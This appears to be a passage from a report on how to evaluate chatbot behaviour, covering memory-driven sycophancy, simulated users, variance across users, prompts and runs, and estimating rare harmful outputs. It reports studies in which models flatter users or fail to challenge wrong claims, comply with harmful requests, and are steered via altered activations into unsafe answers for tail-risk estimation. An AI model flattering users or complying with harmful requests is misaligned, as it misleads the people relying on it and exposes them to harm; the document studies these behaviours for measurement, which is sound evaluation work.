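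Zannettou and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of memories, mostly about what the person wanted. Health information was the most common kind of especially sensitive data. Political opinions appeared in about three of the 2,050 memories, and explicit statements of race or gender were about as rare. These counts come from a language model's labels, which matched human labels for personal data 74% of the time on average.

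Only 7% of the memories contained data in the European Union's specially protected categories, such as health or religion, but 54% of the people with memories had at least one such memory. An evaluator who samples people's whole memory files will therefore encounter sensitive data much more often than one who samples individual memories.

A typical one-paragraph persona gives an age, a gender, a job, a town and a political outlook. Few real memory files contain that much demographic detail. Garimella found eight or more demographic attributes in the files of only 17 of the roughly 1,200 people who donated data, and more than a third of the donors had no memories. Personas therefore give the model far more information about identity than most saved memories do, and they leave out the coding projects and formatting preferences that make up much of a real file.

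However, saved memories are only part of what current products can use. ChatGPT's newer memory keeps a broader summary and can draw on past chats and connected apps, so it may have a lot of information about a person whose list of saved facts is short. The donated files are a better basis for invented users than personas, provided the evaluator copies whole files, keeps the empty ones, and treats each file as the minimum information the product has about a user.

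### Same question, different context

An evaluator can measure the effect of context by holding the final question fixed and changing what comes before it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) did this with real histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot that ran GPT 4.1 Mini in one continuous conversation. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and their histories averaged 34,416 tokens.

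The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, based on forum posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each request came with either no context, a student's history, or a memory profile in which a model had summarized that history.

| | Sycophantic without context | Change with history | Change with memory profile |
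|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

The profiles had a much larger effect than the histories on three of the models, although they contained less information. One likely reason is that the profiles came with an instruction to personalize. Sending the same instruction with an empty profile would have separated the instruction's effect from the profile's. Some of the increase in sycophancy with histories also had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated, computer-written conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

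The sizes of these effects are less certain than the table suggests. The statistical model allows the effect to vary with gender and politics, so the published changes strictly apply only to participants who were neither men nor liberals. Only eight of the 38 participants were in that group. Gender and politics made no significant difference, but a study this small could miss a moderate one.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger and more tightly controlled experiment at Meta. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user, and sent them to 14 models under 13 context conditions. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

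| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| That user's one-paragraph profile | +6.97 points |
| A different user's profile | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of science, math and coding questions | −1.45 points |
| 32,000 tokens of personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| The user's profile, then 32,000 tokens of technical questions | +2.42 points |

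A different user's profile had little effect, so the increase comes from the match between profile and message, not from having any profile at all. A test that places the profile directly before the question will overstate the profile's effect late in a long chat, when the two are far apart.

Every model agreed more with a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The choice of messages mattered more than the profile. Without added context, the average rate was 34.2% when the message showed that the user did not welcome disagreement and 14.0% when it showed that they did.

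Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often users receive such answers. The donated memories support that caution. If most of a person's file concerns code and formatting, few of their questions will match anything in it, and the average effect on their answers is probably well below seven points.

### Recorded, simulated or live users

Both experiments used fixed histories and measured only one new answer. As in single-turn replay, the user in a fixed history cannot react to the model under test. This problem gets worse when an evaluator replays several user messages in a row. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives the example of a recorded "yes" or "that one", which makes no sense if the new model has asked a different question.

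A recorded history also contains the old model's opinions, which can reach later chats through memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested this with the Zep memory system. When the assistant in the stored conversation had criticized the user's mistaken view instead of supporting it, later sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. Memories from conversations with an agreeable old model could therefore make its replacement look more sycophantic than it will be once it has written its own memories.

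A simulated user can answer a new question but also introduces errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with real people.

The error introduced by simulated users varies with the task and the people being simulated. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A correction measured on one group or set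 of tasks could therefore increase the error on another.

Using live participants avoids these problems and can also reveal changes in the users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and had them talk with it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another a summary of a long survey about the participant, and the third no personal information. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days and passed an attention check.

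People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but personalization made no detectable difference. Average closeness was 4.16 without personalization, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. Researchers who followed only the memory group would have seen closeness rise and could easily have credited memory. Any live study of memory that lasts several days needs a comparison group that uses the same chatbot without memory for just as long.

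Personalization did affect some other outcomes. After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey. The memory chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, but it had the same personalization instructions as the survey chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain the difference. As with the student profiles, an evaluator needs a control that receives the instructions without the personal information.

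Disclosure of personal information also grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although this result was exploratory. If it holds, memory changes what people tell a chatbot, and histories collected before the feature existed will contain too little personal detail. But the researchers chose each day's topic, so people who use a chatbot as they please might respond differently.

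### How long should the conversation be?

Conversation length depends heavily on the source. Jain and colleagues cite an average of 2.5 turns for WildChat, while the ChatGPT conversations that produced the 2,050 donated memories averaged about 22. The second average is not typical of ChatGPT, because longer conversations have more chances to produce a memory. Still, it suggests that memories come disproportionately from long conversations, which public logs mostly lack.

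The sampling rule matters as much as the source. In a hypothetical product, 90% of conversations have two turns and 10% have 40. The model flatters the user in 1% of its first five replies in a conversation and 5% of later ones.

| Sampling rule | Sample from after turn five | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| First turn of each conversation | 0% | 1.0% |
| Last turn of each conversation | 10% | 1.4% |
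| Random turn from all traffic | 60% | 3.4% |

Only the last rule gives the share of all replies that contain flattery. If long conversations are expensive to run, the evaluator can sample early and late turns separately and reweight them, as with topics.

These rates do not show that length causes flattery, because people who continue for 40 turns may differ from people who stop after two. To isolate the effect of length, the evaluator can cut one long conversation after 5, 20 and 40 turns and add the same test question at each point. The person stays the same, although the topic may change between cuts.

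Long histories can also make a model produce nonsense. Llama 4 Scout did so with 38% of the students' histories, and the researchers excluded those cases from its results. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of sycophancy, but an evaluator estimating what users receive should report the failures as a separate outcome.

### Keeping one test out of the next

No fixed wait will clear a chatbot's memory, although waiting 11 minutes was enough to stop one Google search from affecting the next. Claude saves topics during a conversation, so the next chat can use them immediately. The evaluator needs a mode that does not add to memory, preferably one in which the chatbot can still read what is already there. The table draws on OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, a help page from Google and a report by Android Authority.

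| Mode | Uses memory | Can affect later chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, "Personalized" | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, "Unpersonalized" | No | No |
| Claude incognito chat | No | No |
| Claude with memory off for one chat | No | Yes, through chat search |
| Gemini with personalization off for one chat | No | Yes |
| Gemini temporary chat | No | No |

The first mode suits repeated tests because the stored memory is the same for every question. It is also new. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reported in late August that temporary chats could now use saved memories. Saving the test chat turns it into a regular chat, so the evaluator needs to leave it unsaved.

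ChatGPT and Claude both have modes that ignore memory, but the modes remove different things, so an evaluator can't use them to make the same change to both products. Comparing ChatGPT's "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" settings measures the combined effect of memory, custom instructions and plugins, because "Unpersonalized" removes all three. Claude's incognito chats still use the person's stated preferences and writing styles.

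Claude and Gemini have no equivalent of the first mode in the table, so a test with memory on can leave traces. Deleting the test chat in Claude or in a regular ChatGPT chat can leave behind a memory created from it. The evaluator has to delete that memory too, and the change may take time. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes brought up deleted memories.

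The safest design is to ask each participant only one question with memory on, but this requires many participants. Researchers can use fewer participants by asking each one several questions in random order and checking for carry-over. With 200 participants and ten questions, each question comes first for about 20 people, whose answers to it cannot be affected by earlier test questions. For a behavior that occurs in half of answers, comparing these 20 people with the other 180 gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so only severe carry-over would be detectable. Pooling all ten questions reduces the standard error to about 4 points, if answers from the same person are independent.

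## How many users, prompts and repeated runs are needed?

An evaluator can collect 1,000 model answers across 1,000 users, across 1,000 prompts, or by sending one prompt 1,000 times. Each choice averages out a different kind of variation, so the best mix depends on how large each kind is.

### Why one input gives different answers

The probability of drawing each token depends on a score from the model and on the temperature, T:

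probability of token i = exp(score_i / T) / Σ_j exp(score_j / T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become 69% and 31% at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

Temperature zero should therefore give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many people's requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so the token scores for one request depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one the model picks.

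The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, the new software took 42 seconds instead of 26. An evaluator can use it on their own machines but can't install it behind a company's API. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding also matters at higher temperatures, mainly for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

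A model can word its answers differently from run to run while behaving the same way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent harmful requests to four small open-weight models and had an AI judge label each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave word-for-word identical answers in all five runs for only 17.6% of the requests, but the label changed for only 9.2%. Counting distinct texts would greatly exaggerate how much this model's behavior varies.

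### Use the product's own settings

Evaluators often choose temperature zero to reduce noise, but this can misrepresent what users receive. Suppose the first word of a reply determines whether it flatters the user, and the flattering word has a probability of 30% on every prompt. Users would get flattery 30% of the time at temperature 1, but an evaluator using temperature zero would never see it.

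Lowering the temperature may not reduce the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At T = 1, the variance of one scored answer is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the model's answers. At T = 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

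Evaluators cannot control the temperature of many current models. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 returned no error message when sent a temperature of 1.5, which it does not support. A study could therefore report "temperature zero" for answers generated at the company's default. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) avoids this mistake by sending no temperature and recording the defaults as unknown.

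### Four sources of variance

Suppose an evaluator sends the same P prompts from each of U accounts and repeats each one K times. The result of run k of prompt p from user u is

Y = θ + a_u + b_p + c_up + e_upk

Here θ is the overall rate, a_u is how far this user's average lies from it, and b_p is the same for this prompt. The term c_up is the additional effect of this particular user sending this particular prompt, and e_upk is chance. If these effects are independent, their variances add. An average of n independent effects has 1/n of the variance of one, and the full set of answers averages over U users, P prompts, UP pairs and UPK runs. The variance of the estimated rate is therefore

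Var = σ²_U/U + σ²_P/P + σ²_UP/(UP) + σ²_run/(UPK)

The user variance σ²_U is large if the chatbot flatters some people much more than others, and the prompt variance σ²_P is large if it flatters much more in response to some questions than others. The interaction σ²_UP is large if, for example, the chatbot responds to a question about gun laws with flattery only when the user's saved memories reveal a strong opinion. The last term is decoding randomness. For a behavior that either occurs or doesn't, the four variances add up to θ(1 − θ).

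In the next example, the behavior occurs in 30% of answers, and the four variances are 0.02 for users, 0.04 for prompts, 0.03 for their interaction and 0.12 for runs.

| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 users, the same 20 prompts, one run | 2,000 | 4.8 points |
| The same with two runs | 4,000 | 4.7 points |
| The same with 200 users | 4,000 | 4.6 points |
| The same with 40 prompts | 4,000 | 3.5 points |
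| 100 users, 20 different prompts each, one run | 2,000 | 1.7 points |

Treating the 2,000 answers in the first row as independent would give a standard error of √(0.21/2,000), or 1.0 points, less than a quarter of the true standard error. This estimate is too small because it divides the prompt variance by 2,000 when the study has only 20 prompts. With 20 prompts, the 95% margin of error stays near 9 points no matter how many people take part.

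Giving each person different prompts removes this limit and is closer to real use, where people write their own. Shared prompts are still useful for comparing groups of users, because every group then has the same questions.

The prompt term belongs in the formula only if the result should apply to other prompts. An evaluator who cares only about 20 specific questions on how to vote can leave it out. NIST, the US standards agency, makes this distinction in *New Report* (2026), separating accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems. Treating a model's 495 results as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for a claim about new problems, and about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99.

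The grader can be another source of variance. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI judges scored 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49%. Collecting more answers can't correct for a judge whose scores are unusual. In another of Messing's experiments, with 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that one judge's average.

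### More prompts or more runs?

For a test through an API with no user information, only two terms remain:

Var = σ²_P/P + σ²_run/(PK)

Suppose the prompt variance is 0.04 and the run variance is 0.12, which corresponds to a behavior that occurs in 20% of answers. An evaluator who can afford 1,000 answers might choose either of these designs:

1,000 prompts, one run each: √(0.04/1,000 + 0.12/1,000) = 0.013

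100 prompts, ten runs each: √(0.04/100 + 0.12/1,000) = 0.023

Even unlimited runs of the 100 prompts would leave a standard error of 0.020. If new prompts take no extra work, one run per prompt is always best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) includes a short proof. With P prompts, K runs of each, and a fixed total of T = PK answers, the variance is (Kσ²_P + σ²_run)/T, which grows with K.

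But prompts do cost something if an expert has to write or check them. Let each prompt cost c_P and each run c_run. A budget B then pays for P = B/(c_P + Kc_run) prompts, and the variance becomes

Var = (σ²_P + σ²_run/K)(c_P + Kc_run)/B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. One is Kσ²_P c_run, which grows with K, and the other is σ²_run c_P/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

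K = √[(c_P/c_run) × (σ²_run/σ²_P)]

If a new prompt costs nine times as much as a run, the best number of runs per prompt is K = √(9 × 3), or about 5. The exact number matters little between three and ten. With a budget worth 1,000 runs, the standard error is 3.0 points for five runs per prompt, 3.1 for three or ten, and 4.0 for one.

Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula, but repeats helped less in their data. A typical model's run variance was only a third of its problem variance, because models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by at most 14%. With a cost ratio of nine, K would be about 2. The models were tested on coding problems at a temperature of 0.3, and chat behaviors at a product's normal settings may vary more from run to run.

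The formula also gives the best number of prompts per person. Suppose recruiting a participant costs 20 times as much as collecting an answer, and each person gets different prompts. In the earlier example, the user variance was 0.02 and the other three variances added up to 0.19, so the best number is √(20 × 0.19/0.02), or about 14.

An evaluator can estimate the run variance from a pilot study with two runs per prompt:

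σ²_run = (1 − test-retest agreement)/2

Jennifer Wang and colleagues found average agreement of 94.8% in the chat products they tested, which implies a run variance of 0.026. The run variance of 0.12 used here implies agreement of 76%. The prompt variance is θ(1 − θ) minus the run variance. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems were enough for a rough estimate.

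### When repeats are essential

Two chatbots with the same failure rate can behave very differently. Suppose both give dangerous advice in 20% of answers. The first always gives it on 20% of the prompts and never on the rest, while the second has a 20% chance of giving it on every prompt. Running each prompt once cannot distinguish them. If someone asks each question five times, the first chatbot will give dangerous advice at least once on 20% of questions, and the second on 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

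Repeats are also the only way to find prompts that sometimes fail. If a prompt fails in 10% of runs, a single run will probably miss the problem, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Measuring a noise floor or comparing the consistency of two products also requires at least two runs per prompt.

Larsen measured how often refusals change across repeated runs, using 876 harmful requests with five runs at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Within a single temperature, the average share was 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at 1.0.

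These flip rates depend on the number of runs. A request that a model complies with 5% of the time has a 23% chance of receiving mixed labels in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. The expected test-retest agreement for this request is 90.5% regardless of the number of runs. The judge also caused some of the flips. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labeled the answers to nine of those requests inconsistently.

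For one model, Llama 3.1, the label from a single run matched the most common label across all 20 runs for 92.5% of requests. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is insufficient. That is true for deciding whether a particular request is safe, but one run per request still gives an unbiased estimate of the overall compliance rate, because the chance that a run complies equals that request's own compliance rate.

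Estimates of how many runs are enough can also be too optimistic when small sets of runs are compared with a larger set that includes them. Larsen compared small sets with the full 20 runs they came from, so agreement had to reach 100% at 20. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which measures how often AI search mentions a brand, uses the average of ten runs as the true value and acknowledges that subsets of nine have the same problem.

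If the list of prompts is fixed, some prompts should get more runs than others. In Larsen's tests of Llama, 89% of copyright requests were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running every prompt a few times, then dividing the remaining runs in proportion to each prompt's standard deviation. With only three initial runs, however, a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of showing no failures. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and it would get no more runs. Reserving some extra runs for every prompt reduces this risk.

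*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 answers per model configuration, its method produced intervals a median of 30.6% narrower than uniform random sampling.

### Prompts that share a source

The formulas so far assume that prompts are independent draws. Ten wordings of one question are not, because a model that flatters the user on one wording will probably do so on the others. If prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

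design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In 2024, Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which allow for this correlation. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much less precise scores become when problems come from too few groups. It used school math problems grouped by template, where each template has many versions with different details. Across repeated samples of 100 problems, the standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the sample had ten versions of each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and 100 problems from ten templates give about as much precision as 13 independent problems.

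Based on the design effect, the standard deviation should have grown by a factor of √7.7, or 2.8, but it grew by a factor of about 3.5. The samples of 100 templates used up a large part of the available pool, so they resembled one another more than independent samples would. Qiu's predictions were accurate once they accounted for this. Some groups matter less. Coding tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation by a quarter.

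An evaluator can calculate an interval from grouped data by resampling whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together. In a study with ten answers from each of 100 accounts, the evaluator should resample accounts. This method needs a reasonable number of groups. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Estimating ρ from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval accordingly raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

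### Comparing two models

Using the same prompts makes a comparison between two models more precise, as it does between two waves of a study, because the variation that the results share cancels:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Suppose each model has a prompt variance of 0.04 and a run variance of 0.12, and their rates have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. With 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is:

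| | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 1.8 points | 1.0 points |
| The same prompts | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |

Pairing helps only a little with one run per prompt, because most of the remaining variation is chance. Repeated runs are therefore more valuable for comparing models than for measuring one. If adding a prompt uses nine times as much of the budget as adding a run, the best number of runs per model on each prompt rises from about 5 for measuring one model to about 12 for comparing models.

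Sida Wang found this pattern across many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). In paired comparisons at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, run noise was usually larger than question noise. On a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing or repeats, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. This is compatible with the 14% limit that Zhou and colleagues found, because they measured one model's score at a low temperature, where most of the noise comes from differences between problems. All of Wang's data come from tests with right answers, so the balance between run noise and question noise could differ for behaviors such as flattery.

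Comparing several models requires another correction. Six models form 15 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average if all six were identical. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a single statistical model to extend paired and clustered errors to any number of language models.

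### Small samples

The usual 95% interval for a rate is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of results. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. If none of 30 prompts produces the behavior, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 30 prompts can't prove that the behavior never occurs.

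*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends two alternatives to the usual formula. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that is statistically compatible with the observed one. The Bayesian interval comes from assuming that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely, then updating on the data. For zero out of 30, both give an upper limit of about 11%. For three out of 30, the usual formula gives −1% to 21%, while the Wilson interval runs from 3% to 26%.

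In simulations with 100 questions and true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on average. The formula does much worse when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If a behavior occurs in 1% of answers, 37% of samples of 100 will contain no cases, and each of those samples gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Resampling the data does not help, because resamples of a sample with no cases also contain no cases.

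Both alternatives assume independent results, so 30 users with 100 answers each do not count as a sample of 3,000. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, the only method with accurate coverage was a Bayesian model that included the groups. An evaluator without such a model can randomly choose one answer per user and calculate a Wilson interval from those 30 answers. This discards most of the data, but the interval is valid for the user-weighted rate if the users are a random sample.

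## How can behaviors too rare for a plain sample be measured?

Even a sample with no cases limits how common a behavior can be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. The trials have to be independent and come from real operating conditions.

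Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test that finds no harm can provide little evidence about rarer harms. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%.

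Estimating a rare rate takes far more data than putting an upper bound on it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth that size takes about 10 million runs. With far fewer than 100,000 runs, the estimate is nearly always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that an estimate of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

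The rule of three also applies only to behaviors the evaluator has already defined. For failures nobody has thought of, the classic Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new type of failure. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 12 types each appear once in 10,000 tests, the estimated chance is 0.12%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit for this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. A developer can therefore keep testing until the limit is low enough, whereas stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

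### From turns to people

Suppose a million people each receive 1,000 replies a year, and 1 reply in 100,000 contains a serious failure. The failures might be spread evenly across users, or they might all happen to 0.1% of them, perhaps because of something in the memories the model stores about those users.

| | Spread evenly | All in 0.1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
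| Users who meet at least one | about 9,950 | about 1,000 |
| Failures per affected user | about 1 | about 10 |
| Chance that 300 users' full histories contain none | 5% | 74% |

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, and states that this assumes independence. The expected total does not depend on that assumption, as the first row shows, but the number of people affected does.

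Clustering also weakens the rule of three. An evaluator who found no failures in the 300 histories might count 300,000 replies and report an upper limit of 1 in 100,000. But if failures cluster by user, the sample has only 300 independent units, and up to 1% of users could be affected. Drawing one reply from each of 300,000 users would make the limit of 1 in 100,000 valid, but it could not show whether failures were concentrated in a few users. Long conversations raise the same problem if one failure makes the next more likely.

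### Oversampling risky prompts

Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. They suggest stratified sampling, which draws more of the conversations likely to go wrong. As with topics, the method then weights each group by its share of real use divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose a classifier that takes little compute marks 1% of real prompts as risky. The model fails on 1 in 1,000 of these and on 1 in a million of the rest, so the overall rate is 1.1 failures per 100,000 prompts. A plain sample of 100,000 prompts would contain about one failure, with a 33% chance of none. The evaluator instead draws 50,000 prompts from each group.

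| | Risky | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 1% | 99% |
| Share of sample | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected failures in 50,000 prompts | 50 | 0.05 |

With 50 failures in the risky group and none in the ordinary group, the estimate is 50 × 0.02/100,000, or 1.0 per 100,000. The standard error for the risky group's contribution is 0.14 per 100,000. A plain sample would need about 4.5 million prompts to estimate the overall rate with the same relative precision.

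However, about one such study in 20 will include a failure on an ordinary prompt. That failure has a weight of 1.98, as much as 99 failures on risky prompts, so it triples the estimate to 3.0 per 100,000. Even if no such failure appears, the failure rate on ordinary prompts could still be up to 6 per 100,000, by the rule of three. Oversampling gives a precise total only if the evaluator has good reason to believe that ordinary prompts are almost free of failures.

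Leaving out a group can cause a larger error. If the sampling frame excludes a language that accounts for 0.5% of use, and the model fails on 1 in 250 prompts in that language, the estimate misses 2 failures per 100,000 prompts, more than all the other failures combined. As with missing topics, reweighting cannot correct this.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), an item's sampling probability depends on its views and its risk score. A small constant keeps every item's probability above zero. Using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as they were when sampling by views alone.

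Dobi and colleagues also simulated what happens when the sampling relies too heavily on risk scores. With 10,000 draws, moderate use of the scores narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the scores to the fourth power made a fifth of the sample violations, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use, because a few items with huge weights dominated each estimate. A standard warning sign is the effective sample size:

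effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the extreme case, the effective sample size was about 1% of the actual sample size. This measure does not reveal every problem, though. When the simulated risk scores became less accurate, the interval widened by 63% while the effective sample size hardly changed, so an evaluator should also check the number of failures found.

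### Making rare answers common

A prompt that looks safe after one run may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

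To avoid generating so many answers, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that is 10,000 times as likely under the altered model counts as 1/10,000 of a case. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outsider could not use it on ChatGPT.

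Small changes in wording had large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when many people make the same request in different words.

Importance sampling can also fail without any obvious sign. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that versions that search for dangerous prompts often find none when the true probability is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and then return an estimate of zero. In the paper's tests on very small models, the best method depended on whether an underestimate was worse than a false alarm.

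Other methods estimate the probability of a rare event from a series of more common ones. If a tenth of answers pass a first level of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, then 1 in 100,000 answers pass the fifth. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, without access to the models' weights. The approach needed as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution defined by another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

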